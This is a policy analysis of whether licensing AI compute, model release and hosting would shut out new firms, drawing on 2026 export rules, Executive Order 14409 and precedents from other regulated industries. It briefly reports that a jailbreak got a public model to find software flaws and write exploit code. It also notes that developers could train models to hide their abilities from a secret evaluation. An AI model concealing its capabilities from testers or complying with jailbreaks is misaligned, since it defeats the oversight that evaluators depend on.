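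Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence to continue. If the bureau takes longer to decide, they will have to stop serving those customers or risk losing access to American chips. This deadline applies to the operators rather than the regulator, unlike the targets for drug reviews. The deadline will hurt smaller operators most if they depend on a few Chinese customers and cannot quickly replace them.

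The rule exempts chips that recommend products or posts for online shops and social networks, because the bureau considers that use less dangerous. A large online company and a new AI lab could rent identical chips, but only the online company could claim the exemption, because the lab would have no recommendation business. The company might then use some of the chips to train other models. Unless data centres can verify how the chips are used, the exemption favours established internet companies and weakens the safeguard.

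### Nationality or size

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that someone will pass them on to China. Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

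| Buyer of advanced chips for a data centre in Malaysia | Incumbent or entrant | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Large American cloud company | Incumbent | No, with reports |
| New American cloud company | Entrant | No, with reports |
| Large Singaporean cloud company | Incumbent | Yes |
| New Malaysian cloud company | Entrant | Yes |

The exemption depends on a company's nationality, regardless of its size or experience, so an American start-up gets it and a large Singaporean operator does not. But the world's largest cloud companies are American, so the rule is still likely to help incumbents in these five countries. A Malaysian entrant may have to wait for chips that Amazon or Microsoft can install immediately.

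The security argument for the difference is that American officials can investigate and punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. Stan reports that they suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips. But the location of a company's headquarters is a crude guide to risk, since a Malaysian operator with strict checks could be safer than a careless American one. Case-by-case review gives the Malaysian company a chance to prove it is safe, provided it knows what evidence the bureau wants and gets an answer before it runs out of money.

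The Diffusion Rule mixed the two kinds of preference. Universal approval depended on nationality, but only a company with large data centres in several countries would have had much use for it. A rule like that could favour big American firms over small ones, while the exemption in the November rule treats both alike.

Private companies can impose similar limits without a government licence. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia set its cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese business shortly before the rule came out. A partner that had to reduce its Chinese business would probably keep its largest customers and drop smaller or newer ones. Customers may be able to appeal a government agency's refusal, but their only remedy for a supplier's refusal may be to find another supplier.

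### How a licence could entrench incumbents

A domestic licence for American companies could shut out rivals even if officials applied it fairly. Like the safety programme in the first section's example, it might cost a small lab about as much as a large one, because both would need much the same lawyers, security staff and record systems.

Delay would be especially expensive because chips lose value quickly. Suppose an entrant spends $100 million on chips for a data centre and then waits six months for an inspection. If the price of computing halves every two years, equivalent chips will cost about $84 million by the time the entrant can start. The entrant will have lost about $16 million, while an incumbent with a licensed data centre will have been training models throughout.

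In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed a "know-your-customer" scheme, modelled on banking, in which cloud companies would identify customers who rented very large amounts of compute and report the riskiest cases to the government. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs. Such checks make sense because cloud companies already know how many chips their customers are using, while officials might not find out until much later.

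But a check thorough enough to catch a dangerous customer may also reveal a competitor's plans. A cloud company might learn how large a model the customer intends to train, when training will start and who is paying. If the cloud company also sells AI models, it could use that information, or it could delay the customer by asking for more documents while it brought its own model to market. AT&T delayed MCI and other competitors in similar ways. FTC staff have raised concerns that cloud companies could do this, but those concerns are not proof that they have.

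Cloud companies would tend to err towards refusal, as government regulators do, even if they wanted to treat their rivals fairly. A cloud company could face penalties for serving a customer that turned out to have a hidden Chinese owner, but would lose only one customer's fees by turning away a safe one. Under the November rule, data centres are expected to look for indirect as well as direct ownership. A start-up with several foreign investors may therefore be harder to clear than a well-known public company, regardless of the true risk.

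Security standards could have a similar effect. In a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights, Nevo and colleagues set out five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to stop the most capable governments. Only very rich companies could attempt that level. But if a small lab's model would be as dangerous as Google's if stolen, it needs the same protection, and a standard that required this would not be favouritism. A standard would favour large firms unfairly if it demanded something they happened to have, such as their own data centre campus, when a small firm could protect its model just as well in another way.

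### Would a high threshold solve the problem?

Supporters of compute licences argue that a high threshold would apply only to firms that already spend vast sums. Sastry and colleagues recommended leaving small-scale computing out of any controls. Licence costs would then be small compared with the price of the chips, and that price, rather than the licence, would keep new firms out.

Licensing could entrench the largest AI firms if compliance costs are high relative to what smaller developers spend on training. If a licence cost each developer $20 million in staff, security and paperwork, it would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, which would hardly deter anyone who could raise the $1 billion. It would add 20% to the cost of a $100 million run, enough to put off some investors.

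Suppose that the price of compute halves every two years and the cost of the licence stays the same. After four years, the licence adds 80% to the cost of the smaller run, which is now $25 million, and 8% to the cost of the larger run, which is now $250 million. The assumption about prices is realistic. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's data centre chips doubled every 1.44 years and their release price every 5.03 years. Computing power per dollar therefore doubled 1/1.44 − 1/5.03 ≈ 0.5 times a year, or about once every two years. Prices can depart from this trend when chips are scarce. Downing reports that black market prices for racks of Blackwell Ultra chips had surged to $2.8 million.

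If the government fixes the threshold as an amount of computing, the cost of a run that just reaches it after t years is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/2),

where C₀ is the cost today. A firm with a budget of B can first afford such a run after 2 × log₂(C₀/B) years. A threshold that costs $1 billion to reach today would therefore catch firms with $100 million after about six and a half years, and firms with $25 million after ten and a half. One that costs $100 million to reach today would catch firms with $25 million after only four years.

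The November rule's threshold would catch small firms from the start if the government applied it domestically. A company could reach it by spending $9 million to $19 million a year on chips, so a $20 million licence would cost more than a year's computing. The threshold would be a poor model for a general licence, though it may suit a policy meant to restrict China.

### What raising the threshold would cost in safety

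The government could avoid catching small firms by raising the threshold as compute gets cheaper. In the example, it would have to double the threshold every two years to keep the cost of reaching it at $1 billion. But developers also learn to build equally capable models with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

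If that pace continued and chip prices kept falling, the cost of matching today's $1 billion model would fall to a quarter each year.

| Years from now | Cost of reaching a fixed threshold ($m) | Licence cost as a share of that | Cost of matching today's $1 billion model ($m) | Compute needed to match it, as a share of the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2% | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 707 | 3% | 250 | 35% |
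| 2 | 500 | 4% | 63 | 13% |
| 4 | 250 | 8% | 4 | 2% |

After four years, a fixed threshold would cover firms that could spend $250 million on a training run, but not a firm that had matched today's most capable model for $4 million. To cover that firm, the government would have to cut the threshold to a sixty-fourth of its original level, and the $20 million licence would then cost five times as much as the training run. If the government instead quadrupled the threshold to protect smaller developers, it would stop reviewing runs that cost between $250 million and $1 billion, even though those runs would produce models far more capable than today's best.

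These figures extrapolate from past trends and are not a forecast. They also measure capability by training compute alone, although companies now improve models in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer before they answer. This weakens the threshold further, because someone could make a model more dangerous after training without using enough compute to need a licence.

Whether a rising threshold is acceptable depends on how long a capability stays dangerous. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in 2023 that the biggest spenders on compute usually reach new capabilities first, which gives society some time to prepare before others catch up. If a model can find flaws in software, for example, companies may be able to fix most of them before other developers have similar models. A threshold that moves up with the frontier would then cover the riskiest period. The argument is weaker for a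 capability that stays dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because a cheap model in 2030 would do as much harm as an expensive one would now.

### How much time a licence would buy

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, show how short that period can be. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Benchmarks may not capture everything that makes a model useful or dangerous.

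A new firm that wants to sell AI services can download a model that was nearly the best in the world a few months ago and adapt it for far less than $1 billion. A licence required only for very large training runs would not stop it. But the firm would still need chips to serve its customers, so a threshold based on cluster size could require it to get a licence once its service became popular, even if its model had become no more dangerous. It would also depend on other companies to keep releasing their weights.

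An entrant that wanted to build its own leading model would be in a worse position. A six-month wait for a licence could set it back by twice the time that separates the best open-weight model from the best closed ones. Its model might then be no better than one that customers could download for free. An incumbent that already had a licence would not face that wait.

The short gap also weakens the safety case for licensing compute alone. If a licensed company trains a dangerous model and another developer releases the weights of a similar one three months later, the licence has provided only three months of control. It could provide more if it also slowed the developers who release their weights. In November 2026, the Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips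 in overseas data centres. That suggests compute controls can slow a serious competitor, and that the same controls can delay both dangerous models and cheap models that new firms could use.

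## Would licensing the release or hosting of AI models shut out new firms?

A compute licence can miss a dangerous model that someone trained with little compute or improved after training. A model licence, meaning government permission to release an AI model or host it for others, would cover the finished model, much as FDA approval covers a finished drug. No American law requires one. But in June 2026 officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay another, under standards they have not published. So far this process has restrained only incumbents. It would probably be harder on a new developer, which would have less to offer in negotiations and less money to last through them. It could also hurt firms that build products on other companies' models, because officials now help decide who gets the best models first.

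### The debate in 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress to create an agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Microsoft's president soon made a similar proposal.

The safety case for licensing was that some harms would be too severe to deal with afterwards in court. As Smith argued in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), a government could attach conditions to the data centre, the training and the release. A licence for release alone would not stop a foreign government from stealing a model during training. A release licence would require a developer to test its model for dangerous abilities, fix what it found and monitor how people used the model.

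Smith also warned that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and that overly complex rules could lock in a few powerful companies. Immature testing makes that lock-in more likely. Evaluators who are unsure what evidence would show that a model is safe might cause the kind of delay that pioneering medical devices face at the FDA, and small firms would be least able to withstand it.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, opposed licensing AI in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). He had overseen more than three million spectrum licences and thought they had come to protect the firms that held them, because those firms gained economic power and used it politically to weaken their obligations. He also expected people to evade AI licences by using free models, much as pirate broadcasters evade radio licences.

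The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar point about evasion in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Training Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, took 384 chips about 60 days. At the lowest rental price they cite, $1.44 per chip per hour, that would cost about $800,000. They thought licensing would work for a few years at most before too many people could afford to build such models. In the meantime, they argued, thousands of applications would depend on the same few models, so a flaw in one model could affect them all.

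These objections are strongest against a licence that only a few firms can hold. Spectrum is scarce, so licensing one firm often keeps another out, but a government could license every AI developer that passed a test. Wheeler wanted standards that applied to everyone, like the FCC's limits on radio signals from household devices, including a talking Elmo doll. Such standards resemble the registration of telephones. But a model would be harder to test than a device's radio signal, which a laboratory can measure, because the model's danger depends on what users manage to get it to do.

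Altman's support for licences made critics suspect that OpenAI expected to benefit from them. That doesn't prove licences would have hurt its rivals. When officials limited the release of an OpenAI model in June 2026, the company objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass the threshold for "covered frontier models". The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could ask whether a model they were working on would be covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing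 the model to other "trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners.

Hayes, Jolson and colleagues describe the 30 days as a review before public release in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The order's wording allows a longer delay, because the 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long those partners may have exclusive access. If partners had the model for 45 days after a 30-day review, the public would wait 75 days.

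The threshold depends on what a model can do rather than who made it, so it formally treats incumbents and entrants alike. But because the test is classified, a new developer cannot easily check its own model before approaching the government. Some secrecy is justified because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to hide what it can do. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which may help developers that officials already know.

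The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it over unfair treatment, just as Custodia could not get a court to order the Kansas City Fed to open an account for it. Just Security pointed out that a compulsory system would have needed a basis in existing law or a new law from Congress. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that a major developer could decline to take part in a voluntary one.

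### The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, or a way past the safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

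On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, including those who live in the United States or work for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off the models for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

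The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests the order probably relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. An export rule had much the same effect as a licensing requirement for AI models, ten days after the President had disclaimed one.

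Anthropic says its tests showed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. If so, officials restricted Fable 5 for something that rival products could also do. But Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and officials, who restricted the model only three days after its release, may have feared that the jailbreak would unlock more dangerous abilities. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

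Shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the group included about 20 companies.

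| Model | Restriction | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Nobody could use it | 12 June to 1 July | 19 |
| Mythos 5 | Nobody could use it, until selected US organisations regained access | 12 to 26 June | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 | Only about 20 approved companies could use it | 26 June to 9 July | 13 |

A White House official denied that the government had approved OpenAI's public launch, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted." That may be legally true, but OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products, which gave it a strong reason to agree to a request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result an involuntary system of preapproval in practice.

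### Choosing partners in secret

On 17 July CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models early. Until then Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own partners, often including large customers. One unnamed source said future releases of this kind would need explicit government approval for each partner. The White House again said the companies made these decisions. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* repeated the story the next day but relied on CNBC's source, so it is not independent confirmation.

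The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had been able to read it. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

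Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether officials treated Anthropic fairly. The Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, after a dispute over military use of its models, and some observers suspected that the June order was further punishment. The order could have been an honest response to an alarming report. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot check whether GPT-5.5 or any other model should have faced the same restriction.

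If politics played a part, it did not protect incumbents as a group. Officials may favour companies they like over companies they dislike, whatever their size. A new firm with allies in the White House could do better than an incumbent without them, although large companies usually have more chances to gain such allies.

Amazon's role raises a different concern because a competitor's report can now lead to a product's withdrawal within days. Amazon competes with Anthropic, although it has also invested in the company and sells access to its models. There is no sign that Amazon's researchers meant to hurt a rival, and a government needs outsiders to report dangerous flaws. But dentists in North Carolina used complaints to a public board against cheaper rivals, and AI companies could do the same if officials acted on reports before checking whether other models had the same flaw.

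### New developers

The June restrictions ended within three weeks, but both companies had a great deal to offer the government. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It was already dealing with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and the national security agencies. As part of a closer partnership, it promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work beside official evaluators and a significant amount of computing power. A start-up with 40 employees could not match that, and if officials came to expect such help from every developer, only large firms would be able to provide it.

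Anthropic could also keep selling its older models. Suppose an incumbent and a start-up each lose their newest model for 19 days, and nine tenths of the incumbent's customers use an older model instead. The incumbent loses a tenth of its sales during that time, while the start-up, which has no older model, loses all of them. A start-up earning $4 million a month would lose about $2.5 million, and its customers would have to find another supplier.

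The nationality rule could do even more damage. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. The cost of such controls is largely fixed. A similar order would also shut foreign employees out of their own company's model, which could stop work at a small lab whose chief scientist was not American.

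Officials already know the incumbents' models better. The Commerce Department had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). An evaluator who has tested four earlier models from one company knows where to look for problems in the fifth. As with familiar drug companies in Carpenter's model, that could speed up review even if officials did not intend to favour the company. It would become favouritism if a new developer asked for the same testing and could not get it.

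Incumbents are also helping to write the standards. Anthropic is drafting a way to rate jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attack would take and how easily others could find the technique. The first criterion should help an entrant whose model is behind the frontier, because a jailbreak of that model would add little. But Anthropic also plans to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five full-time employees. If that became the norm, the cost would be negligible for Anthropic but noticeable for a small developer.

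Most new developers probably fall below the threshold for now. That could change quickly if the threshold stays fixed, since in October open-weight models were only six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. A new firm that adapts a downloaded model could then need a review designed for the most advanced labs.

A licensing delay may keep hurting a new developer after its model reaches the market. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a firm that adapts an AI developer's model for its own product. As the firm gains experience, adapting that model becomes cheaper, but some of the experience is useless with a rival's model. If a review holds up an entrant for two months, its potential customers spend those months getting better at using an incumbent's model. The entrant then has to offer enough to make up for the experience they would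 lose by switching. This effect would be smaller if most of their experience carried over to the entrant's model.

Review may still be worthwhile, because a few weeks of restricted access can give hospitals and banks time to fix flaws before criminals have the same model. But the government has not published how many flaws the partners fixed in June and July, or whether attacks increased once the public had access. Without that information, nobody can say how much the delays improved safety.

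### Hosts of open-weight models

A host runs a model on its own or rented chips and charges customers to use it. If the developer has published the weights, a small company can become a host without training its own model. Many hosts also adapt the model. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published versions derived from Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

The effect of a hosting licence on new firms would depend on whether the government approved each model or each host. Suppose a safety test costs $200,000 and 50 companies want to host the same model. If one test covers them all, as one registration covered every telephone of the same design, they could split the cost and pay $4,000 each. If each company has to pay for its own test, the $200,000 would be a tenth of annual revenue for a host with $2 million in sales, but only 0.02% for a cloud company with $1 billion.

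The government still has a reason to look at individual hosts, because a host could make an approved model dangerous by removing its filters or ignoring suspicious customers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have the same underlying model, but their safeguards make one suitable for the public and the other not. The government might approve the weights once and set simple rules for how hosts monitor their customers, with stricter checks only for models that could do serious damage.

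Approving every adapted version of a model would be impractical. If the government had 100 teams and each took a month per model, they could review 1,200 a year, and the existing Qwen versions alone would take 125 years. Most of those versions are presumably harmless, but a small change can strip out a model's safeguards, so exempting adapted models would let some without safeguards avoid review.

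Executive Order 14409 invites developers to take part in its framework but does not mention hosts, so an American company that hosts a model from Moonshot seems to fall outside it, although the unpublished version might treat such a company differently. For now this could help new hosts, because customers who cannot get a delayed American model may choose an open one. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on the day of CNBC's report, and the model outscored Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, complained that the rest of the world would not follow American rules.

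The same gap weakens the safety case for licensing, because keeping an American model from the public for a month achieves less if a similar one is free to download. A hosting licence could narrow the gap, since most people don't own enough chips to run the largest models themselves. But a criminal group that could afford the chips would not need a host, so the burden would fall mainly on companies serving ordinary customers.

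### Firms that build on other companies' models

Far more companies build products on AI models than train them. Those building products depend on a supplier that may also be a competitor. Anthropic, for instance, sells a coding tool, Claude Code, and also sells model access to companies that make rival tools.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) analyses a supplier in this position. The supplier can give rivals slower or less reliable service than it gives its own application. Some of the rivals' customers will then switch to the supplier's application, but the supplier loses fees if rivals shrink or leave.

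Suppose the supplier makes $10 a month in profit on each customer of a rival coding tool and $20 on each customer of its own. It slows the rival's service, and 1,000 of the rival's customers leave, which reduces the supplier's profit by $10,000 a month. If 600 of them switch to the supplier's tool, it gains $12,000, for a net gain of $2,000 a month. If only 400 switch, it gains $8,000, for a net loss of $2,000 a month.

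In Besanson's model, the supplier gives its own application better service when

αm·s₀·[(1 − s₀) + s] > pρη/q.

The left side is the gain from taking customers. It depends on the share of an application's quality that comes from the AI model (α), the supplier's profit margin on its own application (m), and the market shares of that application (s₀) and of each rival (s). The right side is the access fees lost. It depends on the fee (p), the chance that a rival enters the market (ρ), how strongly that chance responds to the quality of service (η), and the quality that rivals get (q). A supplier therefore has more reason to discriminate if its own application is very profitable, and less if it earns high fees or its rivals can easily switch to another supplier.

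The paper's logic is sound, but its numbers are not reliable. Besanson estimates that the gap between the quality of service Google gives itself and the quality it gives rivals would be about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. In his equations, with the cost parameter set to 1, the quality of service Google gives itself is αm·s₀(1 − s₀). He sets α at 0.8 and m at 0.4, and s₀(1 − s₀) can never exceed 0.25, so neither that quality nor the gap can exceed 0.08. His ranking of companies by risk deserves little weight, and he presents no measurements showing that any of them gives rivals worse service.

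Besanson then considers a supplier that keeps its best model for selected partners. The supplier gains more from excluding rivals as the capability gap between the restricted and public models widens, or as the share of paying customers who cannot use the restricted model rises. He measures the gap as a fraction of the restricted model's score, so if the public model scores 60 on a test and the restricted one 80, the gap is (80 − 60)/80, or 0.25. For the preview of Mythos that Anthropic gave to about 12 partners in April, he puts the gap in cybersecurity at 0.25 to 0.40 and the excluded share at 95%. But Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, so the excluded share was close to 100%.

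Besanson argues that ordinary competition does not erode this advantage, which lasts until the supplier releases the model. That seems too strong, because excluded firms can switch if another developer builds an equally good model and offers it to everyone. Kimi K3 arrived less than six weeks after Fable 5. But a few weeks can matter. If two start-ups search companies' software for flaws and only one is a trusted partner, a month's head start on a much better model could help that firm find flaws its rival missed and sign up customers on one-year contracts. The rival might then have to wait a year for another chance at those customers, even though it had the same model a month later.

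Besanson accepts that restricting access to a model may benefit society if the model could harm outsiders. He judged that Project Glasswing met his conditions for a genuine safety measure because Anthropic had explained its purpose, promised a wider release once safeguards were ready, and included competitors such as Google and Microsoft. Including competitors protects incumbents from each other but does little for a start-up that isn't invited.

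His model assumes that the supplier chooses its partners. Under the framework, officials share that choice, which could help new firms because the government does not sell a coding tool and gains nothing by excluding a company that does. But officials also have reason to choose organisations they know, and the order's stated aim is to protect critical infrastructure, so large banks and established security companies are obvious candidates. If about 20 companies get a model first and most of them are large, every new firm that competes with one of them starts at a disadvantage.

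Whether early access gives a firm a commercial lead depends on what the firm uses the model for. A software company that uses it to improve its products gains one, while a hospital that uses it to repair its own systems becomes safer without taking business from anyone. GPT-5.6 is a general-purpose model, so its early users could have done either. To find out whether they gained an unfair lead, a researcher would need to know who they were, what they used the model for, and whether their sales grew faster than those of similar firms that had to wait.

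### Evidence from China and India

China has required approval for public AI services since August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The rule does not cover research or systems that companies use only internally.

New firms were among the first to win approval. Baidu, an established internet company, opened its chatbot to the public on 31 August 2023, as did the start-ups Zhipu, MiniMax and Baichuan, the last of which was less than five months old. Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, opened its chatbot two weeks later. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year. Moonshot, which makes today's leading open-weight model, was founded in 2023 and has operated under this system for almost its whole existence.

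Two features of the registration system may have helped new firms. A company that builds on a registered model can use a simpler local procedure, and 105 applications went through it in 2024. A technical document published that February also specified what applicants should test. For example, a model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. However, the document also required companies that built on someone else's model to choose a registered one, which protected the developers already on the list.

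Firms still faced some uncertainty despite the published numbers. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company had failed on its first attempt without a clear explanation. It asked other companies what they had done and passed on its second attempt, after a process that took months. A firm with good contacts would have found this easier. The regulator does not publish waiting times, so there is no way to tell how typical this was or whether start-ups waited longer than large companies.

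China's experience shows that firms can enter a market quickly even when approval is compulsory. The published lists leave out firms that failed, gave up or never applied, so approval may still have kept some firms out. The Chinese government also wanted a strong AI industry and may have approved applicants more readily for that reason. The assessment deals largely with political content, so it is a poor guide to how long a test for dangerous hacking skills would take, or whether such a test would make anyone safer.

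India briefly tried a broader rule. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still under test. Every AI model makes mistakes, so the rule could have covered almost all of them. Start-up founders protested. On 4 March a minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote on social media that the rule was meant for large platforms and that start-ups did not need permission. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that asked for warning labels instead.

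Two weeks were too short to reveal any effect on entry or safety, but the episode shows how much a vague rule can leave to officials' discretion. The written advisory had no exemption for start-ups, so for eleven days a new firm had to decide whether to rely on a minister's post saying it was exempt and launch.

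## What safeguards could an AI licensing system borrow?

Regulators in banking, telephones, radio and medicine have tried at least eight safeguards that an AI licensing system might copy. Their effects on market entry are generally better documented than their effects on safety, because new firms and approval times are easier to measure than prevented accidents.

| Safeguard | Main case | Effect on entry | Effect on safety | Strength of evidence |
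|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published standards with independent certification | Telephone registration under Part 68; FDA guidance on devices | Ended the need for AT&T's protective device; later device reviews about 40% faster | No serious harm to the network came to light; not measured for devices | Moderate on speed, thin on safety |
| Limited access | Kraken's trial account at the Fed | Let in one unusual bank | Caps the Fed's losses, but not money laundering | Weak, because it is so recent |
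| Deadlines | Drug review after 1992 | Approval about six months faster | Disputed | Strong on speed, weak on harm |
| Public records of applications | The Fed's account database | Not measured | Not measured | Weak |
| Written reasons with appeal | Carterfone | AT&T could not explain the harm, and its ban fell | The FCC found no material harm | A few cases |
| Barring rivals from the decision | North Carolina's dental board, which had no such bar | Dentists drove out cheaper teeth whiteners | Complaints rarely mentioned harm | Good on the problem, weak on the remedy |
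| Set-asides | Mobile licences in Britain and Canada | New operators entered, but incumbents later bought many | None expected, since interference limits applied to everyone | Good on entry, mixed on survival |
| Rewards or penalties for facility owners | Long-distance permission for the Bell companies (section 271) | Agreements with AT&T came about a year sooner than GTE's | Not tested | Fairly good, but GTE was the only comparison |

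### What is different about AI models

Certification suited telephones partly because AT&T's rivals could read the limits and test their own products against them. A new AI lab cannot do that with the classified cyber test under Executive Order 14409. The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, but less reason to hide which abilities the test measures, what score counts as dangerous, which tools the model may use and what safeguards would reduce the risk. It could publish those details, as school examiners publish a syllabus while keeping the exam paper secret, and release old questions for practice.

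A secret test also needs rules about retakes, because luck affects the score. Suppose a test consists of 100 hacking tasks, and the government restricts any model that solves at least 50. A model that would solve 45% of such tasks in the long run has about an 18% chance of reaching 50. A more dangerous model that would solve 55% has about a 13% chance of falling below 50. If its developer could take the test five times with new tasks and submit only the lowest score, that chance would rise to just over half. Adding the results together would be safer. With 400 tasks and the same 50% threshold, the chance of either mistake is less than 3%.

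Approval can also go out of date within months, because people find new ways around an AI model's safeguards and developers add tools that let it do more. So approvals need to expire, or officials need the power to reopen them. The cost of repeating the whole review each year would fall hardest on small labs, so it would be better to retest only what had changed. A lab also needs some protection from changes to the criteria while its application is pending, except when officials discover a serious new danger.

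A company can switch off a model it hosts, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Because some harm is irreversible, a regulator's missed deadline should never lead to automatic approval, as it could for American drugs before 1962. Limited access works better for hosted models, because the host can limit how many people use them and watch for misuse.

Even then, a cap on customers helps with only some dangers. Suppose one customer in 10,000 wants to build a weapon. A service with a million customers would have about 100 such people, and a service capped at 10,000 would have about one. But the smaller service would still have a 63% chance of having at least one. A cap is useful against fraud or routine hacking, where harm grows with the number of users. If one person could cause a catastrophe, the host would have to vet its customers or block the dangerous ability.

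Few people are qualified to judge a frontier model, and many of them work for the labs or used to. If the government barred everyone with ties to a rival, it might have nobody to run the tests. AT&T's engineers sat on the 1970 panel and helped design telephone certification, but the FCC made the final decision. Similarly, a rival's researchers could report a flaw in a model and explain how it works. An official with no stake in any lab would then check whether other models had the same flaw and decide what to do.

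Set-asides could also help with the shortage of evaluators. If the government has 20 testing teams and the largest labs keep all of them busy, a small lab has to wait even if the criteria are fair. Reserving two teams for new applicants would shorten the wait without lowering the safety standard. The government could also borrow from section 271 by promising cloud companies faster approval for their own clusters if they serve competing labs on equal terms. This would work only while the companies still wanted something from the government.

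### Court rules for permits that restrict speech

A government may need to stop a dangerous model before finishing its investigation. American courts have dealt with a similar problem in film censorship. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state conceded that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction.

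Maryland's law set no firm time limit for a final decision, and a cinema whose film was rejected had to start the court case itself. In an earlier case, the exhibitor had needed six months to win on appeal. Justice William Brennan wrote that "because the censor's business is to censor," a board might be less responsive than a court to free speech. Other gatekeepers also lean towards refusal, though usually because they fear blame.

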